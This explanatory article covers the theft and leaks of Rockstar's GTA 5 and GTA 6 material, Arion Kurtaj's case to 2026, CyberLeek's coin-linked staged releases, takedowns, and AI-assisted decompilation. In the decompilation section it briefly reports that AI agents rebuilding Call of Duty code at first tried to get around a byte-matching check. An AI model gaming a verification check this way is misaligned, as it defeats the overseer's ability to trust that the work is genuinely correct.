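In a statement on September 19, Rockstar confirmed that an intruder had downloaded confidential information, including early footage of the next *Grand Theft Auto*. The statement did not mention source code.

Rockstar said the breach cost it $5 million to deal with, plus thousands of hours of staff time. That figure came up in court in December 2023, a few days before the GTA 5 code was online, so it can't include any harm done by the code's release. It is also the company's own estimate, and the press reports do not break it down. TechSpot puts the damage to all the companies Kurtaj attacked at about £10 million. Prosecutors said he and other members of the hacking group Lapsus$ stole at least $300,000 from individuals, mostly by using company data to find cryptocurrency investors. He seems to have earned nothing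 from extorting Rockstar.

### How the GTA 5 code came out

Links to the GTA 5 source code appeared on December 24, 2023, on Discord, on a website and in a Telegram channel that had carried stolen Rockstar material before. The channel's owner, who went by Phil, paid tribute in the same post to Kurtaj, whom a judge had sent to a secure hospital three days earlier. BleepingComputer looked at the files and thought they were probably genuine, but could not reach Rockstar for confirmation over the holiday.

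The code had apparently circulated privately for at least four months. The malware collectors at vx-underground said they had spoken to the leaker on Discord. The leaker claimed to have received the code in August 2023 and to have posted it to stop fraud in the GTA 5 modding community, where scammers had supposedly been selling source code they did not have.

If that account is true, Kurtaj probably did not supply the code in August, because police had arrested him eleven months earlier. At least one other person must then have had a copy in the meantime, so the files passed through two or more private holders before anyone posted them. Axel Gembe told a similar story about *Half-Life 2*, in which a copy given to a friend ended up online, but the GTA 5 code took much longer to get there.

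The evidence for this private trading is thin, though. It comes mainly from one anonymous person. The frauds, if they happened, are better evidence of demand for the code than of real copies changing hands, since a swindler only needs a buyer who believes he has a copy. Someone else could have taken the code from Rockstar in a separate break-in, but that seems less likely because Kurtaj had offered exactly this code for sale in 2022 and the person who released it to the public honored him.

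The leaker's stated motive is consistent with the free release of the code. Once anyone could download it for free, nobody had a reason to pay for it, whether the seller was honest or not. Anyone still hoping to sell a copy would have lost money by posting it. Given its timing, the release may also have been prompted by the hospital order, but the leaker did not cite that as the reason, and many leakers prefer holidays because company lawyers are away.

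### Has any GTA 6 source code become public?

As far as the public record shows, only fragments of the code leaked. TechSpot writes that Kurtaj posted "the clips and source code" after Rockstar failed to reply, but does not name the game or say how much code he posted. The Albanian newspaper Gazeta Shqip's report on his sentence, *Hakeri shqiptar i GTA 6, dënohet me 7 vite burg*, says that he published footage and threatened to publish the source code. The two accounts are consistent if TechSpot was referring to the code samples he used to convince doubters.

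Those samples were small. Some reports from September 2022 describe one excerpt of nearly 10,000 lines, apparently scripts that control events in the game. A game of this size has millions of lines, and nobody could build GTA 6 from a few of its scripts. In December 2023, some gaming sites also reported that the GTA 5 files came with a little GTA 6 code written in Python, a language that studios often use for internal tools.

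It is less certain that Kurtaj ever had the complete GTA 6 code. He said he did, and later evidence supported two of his other boasts from that week. He has since admitted the attack on Uber, and the GTA 5 code turned out to exist outside Rockstar. But samples prove only that he could access some of the GTA 6 code, and he could have copied just a few files. He also let his own deadline pass without posting the rest, perhaps because he was bluffing or wanted to keep bargaining. He had little time to decide, because police arrested him four days after the clips appeared.

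| Item from the 2022 theft | First known posting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 90 clips of GTA 6 | September 18, 2022 | Public |
| Samples of source code | September 2022 | Public |
| GTA 5 source code | December 24, 2023 | Public, reportedly after private trading |
| GTA 6 source code | None, apart from fragments | Withheld, if Kurtaj took it |
| GTA 6 test build | None | Withheld, if Kurtaj took it |

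The Rockstar theft led to a public leak of GTA 5's source code, but the files Rockstar most wanted to protect in 2022 were those of the game it had not yet announced. The claim that "the GTA code leaked" is therefore misleading unless it specifies the game.

### Kurtaj's case from 2022 to 2026

Kurtaj pleaded not guilty in 2022. When the case came to court the next year, doctors found that his autism was too severe for him to take part in an ordinary criminal trial. The court instead held a trial of the facts, in which the jury decided whether he had committed the alleged acts, but not whether he had the criminal intent needed for a conviction. It found that he had committed them, and in December 2023 the judge ordered him to stay in a secure hospital indefinitely.

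According to TechSpot, Kurtaj had to stay in hospital until doctors decided he was no longer a danger, which could have meant a few years or the rest of his life. Shepard calls this a life sentence in a "hospital prison", which is harsher than the actual order.

He left the hospital after doctors reassessed him and found him fit for trial. TechSpot dates the finding to a routine assessment late in 2025 and his move to an ordinary prison to January 2026. Shepard dates the finding to January. The two dates for the finding may refer to the doctors' assessment and the decision that followed it.

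On November 16, 2026, at Woolwich Crown Court in London, Kurtaj, now 21, pleaded guilty to every charge. He admitted the attacks on Rockstar, Uber, the phone company BT/EE and the online bank Revolut, as well as assaulting prison workers. The 2023 jury had decided only that he did the acts, but by pleading guilty he accepted criminal responsibility for them.

A week later the judge sentenced him to seven years, but he was allowed to leave court. IBTimes UK's *Gta 6 Hacker Arion Kurtaj Walks Free Despite Seven-Year Jail Sentence* (2026) reports that he was out on licence, which in Britain means he must follow conditions for the rest of the sentence and can be sent back to prison for breaking them. More than four years had passed since his arrest. According to ENIKOS's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek news report, the court released him because he had already spent so long in detention and in the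 hospital.

Gazeta Shqip adds that the court imposed a five-year order to prevent serious crime, which limits what he can do online, including on Telegram and Discord. He used Telegram to send his demand to Rockstar, and the GTA 5 code leaked through both services. The order therefore covers the channels he would most likely use if he still had something to post.

Seven years is far more than the thieves in the older cases received. Gembe got two years' probation for the *Half-Life 2* break-in, and Zammis Clark got a suspended sentence for hacking Microsoft and Nintendo. Clark, like Kurtaj, kept hacking while on bail, so that alone does not explain the difference. Kurtaj also attacked more companies, tried to extort money from some of them, and hurt people while in custody.

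### Did the arrest stop the code from coming out?

Kurtaj's arrest did not keep the GTA 5 source code from the public. At most it delayed the leak, and even that is doubtful. He was trying to sell the code, which gave him good reason to keep it off the internet, and a buyer who wanted it for cheats would also have kept it private. Without the arrest, the code could well have stayed private for just as long. But he might instead have posted it that same week out of anger at Rockstar, in which case the arrest delayed the leak by fifteen months.

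As in Clark's case, someone else evidently still had a copy after the arrest. A thief who fears a raid has reason to leave a copy with a friend.

Custody did not cut Kurtaj off completely either. TechSpot reports that staff caught him with a mobile phone in prison after he had sent the police a taunting text message and posted updates on Snapchat. With the phone, he could in principle have published any files he had stored online or told a friend where to find them. There is no sign that he did so, and none of the charges described in these reports concerns the December 2023 posting.

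The arrest may have mattered more for GTA 6. Kurtaj had specifically threatened to release that code, and four years later it had not appeared, even though it would have caused a sensation at any time before the game went on sale. Perhaps he had the only copy and the police took it. If so, this would be the best evidence that a quick arrest can keep stolen code private.

There are at least two other explanations, however. He may never have had the full code, or he may have shared it with people who have kept it private. The GTA 5 leak is some evidence against the second. Whoever had the Rockstar files in 2023 was willing to post that game's code for free, and it would be odd for the same circle to withhold the much more exciting code for GTA 6. But someone who had it could be afraid of a far more determined response from Rockstar, or could have been waiting for the launch, as the person behind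 the Game Freak leak apparently did with *Pokémon Legends: Z-A*. GTA 6 went on sale on November 19, 2026, so anyone waiting for the launch would have had little time to act by early December.

Kurtaj now has strong reasons not to post anything. A new leak could put him back in prison, and the police would suspect him first.

### CyberLeek's clips and demands

The GTA 6 leaks of 2026 began while Kurtaj was in prison, and nothing published so far connects him to them. On August 18, days before Rockstar was due to show the game in a Netflix program, several clips appeared on a website called CyberLeek. *Group Behind GTA 6 Leak Demands End to Digital Pre-Orders* (Valentine, 2026) describes footage of driving and basketball, and what looked like the game's whole map. It is still unclear whether CyberLeek is one person or several.

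The site also carried a manifesto with three "commandments" for game publishers. Publishers should not take payment for a downloadable game before it is out and critics have reviewed it. They should not charge extra to unlock single-player content that is already in the files a customer has bought. Single-player games should keep working offline after the publisher shuts down its servers. CyberLeek threatened to target any company that broke these rules until the company apologized and promised to do better.

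GTA 6 clearly broke the first rule. Rockstar was taking digital pre-orders, and the boxed version contained a download code instead of a disc. Valentine thought the second rule might also apply, because an edition costing $20 more unlocked extra vehicles and other items. The third had no obvious connection to the game. By October the demands had become more specific. Cluley reports that CyberLeek offered to drop its threats if Rockstar put the game on a physical disc and apologized publicly.

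Players had real complaints about digital-only games, but CyberLeek was also collecting money throughout. In the manifesto, CyberLeek asked for funds for an unexplained "secret project". VGC reports that fans had to send cryptocurrency to vote in polls on what CyberLeek would leak next. Stop Killing Games, a campaign to keep old games playable that shares some of the manifesto's aims, distanced itself from the leaks and told players not to send money.

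### Release tied to the price of a coin

CyberLeek's main source of money was its own cryptocurrency, and it made further releases depend on the coin's price. It told viewers "HIGHER MARKETCAP = MORE LEEKS" when it released the sixth clip on August 21, according to GamesRadar+'s *To "obtain the identity" of GTA 6 leaker, Rockstar parent Take-Two subpoenas*. Over the next three months, CyberLeek went from offering clips to offering a build.

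| Date in 2026 | Posted | Kept back | Condition for the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18–21 | Six clips and a map | More footage | A higher coin value |
| By October 13 | About 25 minutes of new footage | A playable build | A coin value of $30 million |
| November 19 | An Xbox build of about 209 GB, without its main executable | The executable | November 23, or sooner at $15 million |
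| November 23 | The executable | Perhaps another build | None stated, but CyberLeek mentioned trying to get a PlayStation 5 build |

CyberLeek's staged release differs from ordinary extortion in who is supposed to pay. Kurtaj could only make money if Rockstar or a single buyer paid, whereas CyberLeek asked fans for small amounts, so a refusal by Rockstar did not end the scheme. Cluley notes that there was no direct ransom demand. HelloGookie's offer to unlock the *Cyberpunk 2077* code in return for donations was similar, but CyberLeek also offered something to speculators.

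A coin's market value, or market cap, is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence. In an invented example, there are a billion coins and the last one sold for 1.5 cents. The market value is $15 million, even if buyers have spent only a small fraction of that. If the leaker owns a tenth of the coins, that share is worth $1.5 million on paper, but selling it all at once would push the price down. A market value target of $15 million is therefore not a demand for $15 million in cash.

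The coin also gives fans a reason to pay that an appeal for donations would lack. A fan who just wants to play has little reason to donate, because everyone gets the file once it is out, including those who gave nothing. Someone who buys a coin can hope to sell it later for more. But once the last file is out, buyers have nothing left to look forward to, and the price is likely to fall. Buyers who expect this will try to sell just before the target is reached, which makes it harder to reach. The leaker therefore benefits from always having something more to promise.

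The executable came out only on the last day of the countdown, so the coin apparently never reached even the lower target. The countdown may have been a way to avoid looking foolish if the money didn't come. By then most people who wanted GTA 6 and had a console could buy it. The leaked build mattered mainly to people with PCs, because Rockstar had released no PC version.

Estimates of CyberLeek's income are uncertain. Parreno (2026), in *The Hunt Is On For The Identity Of GTA 6 Leaker Cyberleek*, relays a forum member's guess of $4,400 a day and a total of perhaps $40,000 to $60,000. Earning that total would take nine to fourteen days at that rate, but the first clips had come out only three days before the article. Either the coin earned much more at the start or one of the figures is wrong. VGC writes that the leaks had made CyberLeek a great deal of money but gives no amount. The lower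 total is four times the minimum price Kurtaj had asked for the entire GTA 5 source code, and in August CyberLeek had not given away any game files.

Publishing in stages can also persuade skeptics. In October, CyberLeek told doubters to request particular scenes for it to record. Someone with a working build could do this without handing over any files, but someone with only old videos would soon fail. CD Projekt's thieves also proved they had stolen code when they posted the *Gwent* code for free, but they couldn't reverse that release.

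Releasing material in stages is riskier for the leaker than posting everything at once, as the Twitch leaker did, because it gives the owner more time to respond and investigators more evidence. Within days of the first clips, Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two, had asked a New York court to make Microsoft and Discord hand over information about users linked to the leaks, and Parreno (2026), in *Cyberleek Down*, found the leaker's site blocked and new copies already going up. In November VGC recalled that Take-Two had called its investigation "rapidly evolving". No arrest of CyberLeek had been reported by early December.

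### A build, not source code

The files posted in November are a build, and none of the reports about them describes any source code. Hobbyists can translate an executable to run on another kind of machine, but this does not recover the code that Rockstar's programmers wrote, with its names, comments and history.

The first reports also left some doubt about whether the build was real. Mundia (2026), in *Cyberleek releases missing GTA 6 Xbox build executable after leak*, described it on November 23 as an unverified upload. Within hours, however, a project to make a PC version posted on its Discord server that the game "almost boots", according to GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 PC version is close, modders say after Cyberleek releases executable*. IBTimes UK's *GTA 6 Pirates Turn to AI in Shockingly Fast Bid* (2026) reported that some programmers had it running on Windows. The programmers may have been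 exaggerating, but a random collection of files probably wouldn't have produced even a black screen. So the executable is probably genuine, though the build may still be incomplete.

The build's origin is less clear. CyberLeek called it the full November 2026 build and labeled it version 1.0.2.1. VGC thought screenshots of the files seemed to show a development build. Velasco described it as a "ripped" version of the Xbox game, which suggests that someone copied it from a finished release. Parreno cited a programmer who believed it was older than the version people were playing. These accounts could all be partly right, since studios finish a game weeks before launch and then update it.

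Whether the build CyberLeek posted counts as a theft depends on where it came from. It appeared on the day GTA 6 went on sale. If someone made it from a copy that a customer could buy, the upload was ordinary piracy, which happens to almost every popular game. If it is an internal version, someone took it from Rockstar or one of its partners. VGC treats the August clips as authentic, and Take-Two went to court over them. Nobody could have bought the game in August, so the clips must have come from someone with access to an unreleased version.

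The build behind those clips may still be private. CyberLeek wrote in November that it had "an Xbox build this time, not a PC build". This could mean that the earlier footage came from a PC version that CyberLeek then chose not to release or couldn't. In any case, a file labeled November 2026 can't have been the source of clips from August. So the playable build that CyberLeek threatened to post in October is not necessarily the one that came out. CyberLeek also talked in November about getting a PlayStation 5 build if the Xbox files did not work, which suggests that it did not have one yet.

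A member of the *Grand Theft Auto* fan community who calls himself King Julien claims that the build shown in the clips was about a year old and that someone stole it in April 2026. He admits that he is no expert, and he did not publish proof. The hacking group ShinyHunters obtained some Rockstar data in the same month, and Rockstar did not pay the ransom. But *A Hacker Who Attacked GTA 6 Dev Rockstar Games Has Been Caught* (Parreno, 2026) describes the data that ShinyHunters leaked as harmless and much less damaging than CyberLeek's material. In September, Dutch police said they had arrested a 24-year-old member of the group in Amsterdam. CyberLeek posted the Xbox build in November, so if the man was CyberLeek, he had help. The shared month is weak evidence of a link, and for now the ShinyHunters theft is best treated as a separate case.

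Kurtaj had been in prison since January, months before the first CyberLeek clip. He was released on the same day the executable came out, so readers could easily confuse the two stories. If he took the GTA 6 source code in 2022, CyberLeek's releases don't show that anyone else now has it.

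## Once code is posted, how far does it spread and can it be withdrawn?

A company can usually get stolen code removed from the websites that host it, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. A few copies can keep files in circulation. The Space World Pokémon demo, for example, reached 4chan after 20 downloads. However, many people who download leaked code or builds can do little with them, which may limit the effects of a leak more than any takedown.

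### Takedown notices

Websites remove copyrighted files mainly to keep a protection in American law called a safe harbor. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a site that hosts its users' files is generally not liable for infringing uploads if it removes them when the copyright owner sends a notice. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, says in its *DMCA Takedown Policy* that keeping this protection is important because so much of what it hosts comes from users.

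A user who thinks a notice was mistaken can send a counter-notice. The site must then restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner goes to court. The developers of Multi Theft Auto, a fan-made modification for *Grand Theft Auto*, got their project back this way after Take-Two, Rockstar's parent company, did not sue. According to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’*, they said the project contained only their own code and worked with a player's lawfully installed copy of the game.

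Someone who posts stolen source code can't honestly say that. A counter-notice must also include the sender's name and address and accept the authority of an American court, which no anonymous leaker would want to do. The removal of stolen code from any one site is therefore usually final.

A project restored to GitHub can still face a lawsuit, even when the people behind it have a better case than those who post stolen code. One group of fans reconstructed the code of *Grand Theft Auto III* and *Vice City* from the finished games. GitHub reinstated their project when Take-Two did not respond to the counter-notice, but RockstarINTEL reports that Take-Two then sued them in California.

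Owners can also act against files that nobody stole. A fan bought an old Xbox 360 development console at a car boot sale in Scotland and found a 127 GB prototype of *Grand Theft Auto IV* on it. The prototype appeared on the Internet Archive, a free online library, but later disappeared. GTA BOOM's *Rockstar Has Officially Killed the GTA IV Prototype Upload* says Take-Two or Rockstar almost certainly filed a copyright claim, although the uploader apparently received no notice of one.

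### Copies that no notice can reach

Takedown notices work because one company controls the server and can delete the file. A torrent has no such server. A website can remove its link to the torrent, but anyone can post the link somewhere else. The torrent stops working only when nobody is sharing a complete copy. This can happen without legal action, particularly with a huge collection that few people want to store.

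Private copies are even harder to deal with, because the code's owner doesn't know who has them. According to VGDensetsu, a prototype of *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* was stolen a few months before the game's release in 1992. Former Sega employees disagree about whether it was taken from a trade show in New York or through a hack. Unlicensed cartridge makers sold it. In 1999, seven years after the theft, a fan found it on a Chinese website, and people could then download it.

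Takedowns can still deter people who are only mildly curious, since they may give up if the first few links are dead. A determined person will find a torrent, but downloading it carries a legal risk. People sharing a torrent can usually see one another's internet addresses, and a copyright owner can join and record those addresses.

In 2026, Take-Two sought records from Microsoft and Discord to find the leaker. Video Games Chronicle's *Take-Two files subpoenas asking Microsoft and Discord for records* lists the requested data, including registration emails, phone numbers, internet addresses and device identifiers. Take-Two also wanted any material about *Grand Theft Auto*, Rockstar or CyberLeek from the users' online storage. A search this broad could also identify people who had only received files.

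### Fake downloads

In August 2026, files on torrent sites were falsely labeled as the playable version of GTA 6 that CyberLeek seemed to have. TechSpot said they were certainly malicious. No build was publicly available for another three months, so a download link was not evidence that one had reached the public.

CyberLeek posted the executable in November with a message advising people to verify any file before trusting it. One common method is to compare hashes, which are short strings calculated from a file's contents. Even a slight change to the file changes its hash. If a leaker publishes the hash of the real file, downloaders can check whether they have the same file, but not whether that file is safe.

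Someone with the right skills can inspect the files. The malware collectors at vx-underground inspected the November torrent and found real GTA 6 assets, according to Gamereactor's *Cyberleak's leaked GTA 6 build runs into a wall* (2026).

A takedown notice is often good evidence that leaked files are genuine, because the owner knows what its own files look like. Hitmarker's *Take-Two Interactive issues DMCA takedowns on leaked GTA 6 footage* points out that Take-Two all but confirmed the August GTA 6 clips were genuine when it began removing them. CD Projekt's takedowns did the same for the *Gwent* code in 2021. An owner therefore has to choose between leaving the files up and effectively confirming that they are real.

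In a November 24 notice quoted in Output Lag's *GTA 6's unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026), Take-Two wrote that "stolen game files from an Xbox Series build" had been publicly distributed since November 20. The notice makes it very likely that the build is genuine, but where it came from is still unclear. Companies often describe ordinary piracy as theft, and Take-Two has not explained how the files got out.

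### Who used the leaked code

Game historians were among the most eager users of the Nintendo archives. For example, developers had said that *Link's Awakening*, a *Zelda* game for the Game Boy, began as an adaptation of *A Link to the Past*. VGDensetsu reports that the archives contained the world map from *A Link to the Past*, rebuilt with the software used for *Link's Awakening*. But historians could not run most of the early versions of games in the archives until someone compiled the source code.

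Other people used leaked code to move old games to new machines. The source code of *wipEout*, a 1995 racing game for the first PlayStation, leaked in 2022. In *Rewriting wipEout*, Szablewski (2023) describes using it for a nearly complete rewrite that runs on Windows, Linux and macOS and in a web browser. He published his source code. Two other projects based on the game offered more features but kept their code closed, which he found understandable.

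Most developers of emulators, programs that imitate a console so that its games run on a PC, refuse to use leaked console source code, even though they would seem to have the most to gain from it. Their emulators are generally legal because the developers wrote the code themselves after working out how the hardware behaves. If they copied even part of Nintendo's code, Nintendo could claim that the emulator infringed its copyright. Reading the code is also risky, because a programmer who has read it will find it harder to prove that a similar passage is original.

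In 1999, source code and documents for the Nintendo 64 leaked from Silicon Graphics, the company behind its processors. Early emulators used the material and made rapid progress, but according to VGDensetsu, the emulation community needed years to get rid of the resulting legal problem. VGDensetsu calls the Wii code that leaked later a poisoned gift for the same reason.

VGDensetsu also predicted in 2020 that unlicensed manufacturers would build console clones with Nintendo's own code. These manufacturers wouldn't share the emulator developers' worries about copyright. It is hard to check whether any of them did, because they would be unlikely to publish their source code.

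### Cheating and security holes

After several leaks, companies and players have warned that the source code would lead to more cheating. It is unclear how often this has happened. A rise in cheating after a leak would be weak evidence that the leak caused it, because popular online games have cheaters anyway and their number changes with every update. To connect a cheat to a leak, someone would have to show that the cheat relies on a detail its author could have learned only from the source code. Cheat makers sell their products and have no reason to explain how they made them.

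Attacks that exploit security holes are also hard to trace to a leak. An attacker who finds a flaw by reading stolen code will probably not mention the code, and another attacker could have found the same flaw by testing the finished program. A lack of reported harm after a leak is therefore only weak evidence that the code did none. A company that knows about a theft can replace its keys within hours, but correcting flaws in a large program may take months, and players must then install the corrections.

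Harm from stolen signing keys is much easier to trace than harm from leaked source code. When malware carried Nvidia's signature in 2022, anyone could check which certificate its makers had used. But attackers could use those certificates without any of the source code posted alongside them, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of leaked code itself.

### How AI narrows the gap between a build and source code

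AI has made it much easier to get source code from a compiled game without stealing the original. Decompiling a game means working backward from the compiled program to write source code that does the same thing. In a matching decompilation, the new code must also compile to exactly the same bytes as the original program. Decompiling can't recover the programmers' comments, or usually most of the names in the code, because the compiler discards them.

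TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that AI agents are good at decompilation because they can check whether the bytes match and keep trying for hours without a person judging each attempt. Volunteers used to spend hours adjusting a single function, a small piece of a program that does one job. AI is only part of the reason for the recent progress. Many projects that reached milestones in autumn 2026 built on five or six years of volunteer work, and other decompilation tools had also improved.

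The change led one of the hobby's main websites to close. On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, where hobbyists shared tools and followed one another's progress, announced that it was shutting down. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, said that decompiling a moderately sized game had once taken several people years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026, 404 Media) quotes Encounter's view that AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation". People were copying unfinished projects and having AI complete them, often without helping the volunteers whose work they had copied.

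The developer Maurice Heumann used AI agents to rebuild the source code of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, a 2009 shooter, in about three months. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the code from the first month ran but did not behave correctly. Heumann then added a check that compared the new program with the original byte by byte, and the agents at first tried to get around the check. By October the rebuilt code had 99 percent of the game's functions, and 83 percent of those were exact matches. Heumann said the game was fully playable. He put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them.

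Smaller games can still take considerable effort. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes a developer who spent a year studying the problem and building tools before starting on a 2001 Game Boy Advance game, and who had matched 51 percent of it when the article came out. But AI models are improving quickly. SRE-Bench tests how well they analyze compiled programs without the source code. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0 percent of its challenges on the first attempt, compared with 55.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

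Even a perfect match does not recover everything a thief could take from a studio's server. Different source code can compile to the same bytes, so the reconstruction may not look like what the programmers wrote. It also lacks the history of their changes and any part of the game that runs only on the company's servers. Some development builds contain the original names, and Encounter says that recent models make good use of them. A leaked development build may therefore reveal more of the source code than the version sold in shops.

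Keeping the source code secret protects a game already on sale less than it used to, because every customer has a build. This method can't be used on an unreleased game until someone leaks a build.

### The unofficial PC versions of GTA 6

CyberLeek's Xbox build gave programmers a chance to try this on a brand-new game. At first they could do little with it. Amprazis (2026), in *GTA 6*, calls the upload practically useless without its executable. Gamereactor also pointed out that no working emulator for the Xbox Series consoles existed, although CyberLeek had claimed that PC players could have the game "emulated inside a week".

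Programmers used static recompilation rather than an emulator. This technique translates the console program into a PC program before anyone runs it. The best-known project, Leonida, opened on GitHub on November 21, two days before the executable came out. Its developers wrote it partly with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to GamesRadar+. They said it contained no game files or keys, and that users had to supply their own copy of the game with files "already readable on disk".

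The Leonida project's developers said the game almost booted within hours of the executable's release. A later video appeared to show the opening sequence and first-time setup running on a PC, according to GamesRadar+'s *Unofficial GTA 6 PC port scrapped*.

Take-Two's notice of November 24 ended the project on GitHub. GitHub users can copy a project with a click, and Take-Two counted more than 2,900 of these copies, called forks, of Leonida. When a project and its forks number more than 100 and the copyright owner claims that all or most of them infringe, GitHub applies the notice to every one. It disabled 3,007 repositories. That number measures interest in the project, but not how many people had the leaked build or got it running.

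Take-Two called the instruction to bring your own files "intentionally misleading". Leonida had appeared a day after the date Take-Two gives for the leak and worked only with GTA 6, so the company argued that the files had to be the leaked ones. This is a reasonable inference, since most people who bought the Xbox game had no easy way to get its files in readable form, but it doesn't establish that Leonida itself infringed Take-Two's copyright. 2game.info's *GTA VIの非公式PC移植をGitHubが一斉停止 Take-Twoの通知で3,007件* (2026) notes that these are the company's claims and that no court has ruled on them. Take-Two also cited Rockstar's terms of service, which forbid players to decompile its games.

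Take-Two had already sent four notices on November 18 against unofficial versions of GTA 5 that ran on phones, Macs, Windows PCs and web browsers. According to 2game.info, Take-Two said that one of the projects distributed the game's own files. In all four notices, the company argued that a disclaimer telling users to supply the game themselves does not by itself free a project from liability.

Leonida's Discord server, which had nearly 180,000 members according to Free Press Journal's *GTA 6 Unofficial PC Version Taken Down*, also disappeared. The project's lead, who gave their age as 15, blamed Rockstar for the server's removal and quit, also citing school, sports and abuse from adults on Discord. Rockstar's role in the removal is only alleged. Still, the takedowns evidently made it harder for people to work together in public, but did not affect the torrents that held the game.

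Other programmers carried on. TechSpot's *GTA VI unofficial PC ports are already rendering in-game graphics* reported that by November 26 several unofficial versions had reached the game's first chapter, but none was properly playable. The most advanced one ran at 6 to 20 frames per second on a powerful graphics card, compared with 30 on the consoles, and used up to 46 GB of memory. TechSpot expected further work to happen underground. It also mentioned unconfirmed reports that people had copied the PlayStation 5 version's files, which could give these projects a second source.

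### When a download becomes useful

The GTA 6 build was public as soon as strangers could download it. At first, most of them could only look through the art files. A week later, a skilled person with expensive hardware could reach the first chapter, but not play it properly.

A leak's usefulness depends heavily on who downloads it. A historian can learn something from a single abandoned map. Szablewski took a few months to turn old code into a game other people could play. A cheat maker needs code close to the version people are playing now. Emulator developers may understand a console's source code better than anyone else who downloads it, but they also risk the most by using it.

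Leaked files can also become more useful long after someone posts them. The *Witcher 3* archives were available for almost three years before most people could open them. Code that was too large or confusing for a hobbyist in 2020 may be manageable with an AI agent in 2026, and its owner cannot take it back in the meantime.

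## Why was some stolen code posted and other code held back?

Whether stolen code was posted depended mostly on what its holders wanted and how many people had it. A thief with a grudge posted the code at once, while thieves who wanted money waited. Code that passed from person to person often became public even if the original thief wanted it kept private. The code's age, a failed sale and fear of the police each help explain only some cases.

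### Comparing the cases

Most of the motives in the table rest on what the thief or poster said, and the numbers of holders are minimums.

| Code | Apparent motive | Holders before posting | Age when stolen | Sale or ransom | Arrest before posting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Half-Life 2* | Curiosity, status | Two, by Gembe's account | Unreleased | None known | No | Public in two weeks |
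| Nintendo | Curiosity, status, perhaps grievance | Several | Mostly old | None known | Yes | Partly public after two years |
| CD Projekt | Money | A criminal group | Recent or current | Ransom refused; sale doubtful | None known | *Gwent* public in days, *The Witcher 3* in three years |
| Electronic Arts | Money | Unknown | Current | No buyer; EA did not pay | None known | Public within about two months |
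| Twitch | Grievance | Unknown, perhaps one | Current | None known | No | Public in about two days |
| *League of Legends* | Money | Unknown | Current | Ransom refused; sale unknown | None known | No known posting |
| GTA 5 | Money | At least two | Nine years old | No confirmed sale | Yes | Public after 15 months |
| GTA 6 | Money | Unknown | Unreleased | Rockstar did not pay | Yes | Fragments only |
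| *Pokémon Legends: Z-A* | Unclear | Unknown | Unreleased | None known | None known | Public after about a year |

Motive predicts how fast stolen code comes out better than whether it comes out. The Twitch poster released the code in about two days. The thieves who stole from CD Projekt and Electronic Arts held most of the code back while somebody might still pay for it, yet much of it is public now. Different holders of the same files can also have different motives. Arion Kurtaj tried to sell the GTA 5 code, but the person who posted it for free claimed to be fighting fraud among modders. Axel Gembe and Zammis Clark were curious fans who apparently shared their copies with people who had motives of their own.

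The age of stolen code does not reliably predict whether it will be posted. Much of the Nintendo code was decades old, but *Half-Life 2* was unreleased when its code appeared, and the Twitch, *Gwent* and *FIFA 21* code was in current use. Age is a better predictor within a single collection, because holders often kept the newest or most valuable part for last. The Game Freak leaker reportedly promised not to spoil coming games. Extortionists had a different reason to hold code back, since the most wanted code, such as that of *GTA 6* or *Cyberpunk 2077*, gave them the most bargaining power.

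Thieves who fail to sell stolen code have less reason to keep it private, but they may still have no reason to post it. EA's thieves published the files after failing to sell them, but the *League of Legends* code has not surfaced in nearly four years. One reason to post code after a victim refuses to pay is to frighten the next victim. Using a mathematical model, Li and Liao (2021) find in *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* that an attacker who threatens to publish data earns most by always leaking it when the victim refuses to pay and never leaking it when the victim pays. This matters only to attackers who plan more attacks under the same name, and Riot's thieves may not have planned any. None of these cases includes a confirmed sale, so they can't show how a successful sale affects whether code is posted.

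Fear of prosecution is the explanation with the least support. Clark's guilty plea in March 2019 did not deter whoever began posting Nintendo's source code a year later. The Game Freak leakers went offline because Nintendo was looking for them, but the *Z-A* code still came out eleven months later. Fear may have caused some of that delay. Because people can post on an anonymous imageboard, fear may also affect how they post code more than whether they post it.

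The GTA 6 code is the strongest evidence for deterrence, unless Kurtaj was bluffing. Criminals mislead victims about stolen data to get larger ransoms, as Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*. Ransomware research offers little help on deterrence. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues point to a gap in knowledge about whether police action against ransomware works.

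### A formula for the number of holders

The number of people who had the code is a better-supported explanation. The GTA 5 code reached the public through someone other than the thief. The same is probably true of Nintendo's code and, by Gembe's account, of the *Half-Life 2* code.

Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that each of *n* holders has the same chance *p* of posting the files in any year, and that each decides independently. One holder keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all of them keep quiet for *t* years is

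(1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If each holder has a 5 percent chance of posting the files in any given year, the files have about a 90 percent chance of staying private for two years with one holder, but only about a 36 percent chance with ten. The chance falls because more people could post the files, even though each is as discreet as the single holder.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a similar model to test whether large conspiracies could stay secret. The model gives ten holders a 45 percent chance of keeping the secret for two years. It gives 100 holders a 14 percent chance, while the simpler formula gives them less than 1 in 10,000. Grimes's estimates are higher because his model caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, however large the group. If holders act independently, the simpler formula is correct.

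The 5 percent is only an illustration. Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed scandals, assuming each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. The FBI forensic laboratory scandal gave the highest estimate, about 0.025 percent per person per year, or roughly 1/200 of 5 percent. But Grimes deliberately chose high staff numbers, which lower the estimate, and government employees who talk may lose their jobs.

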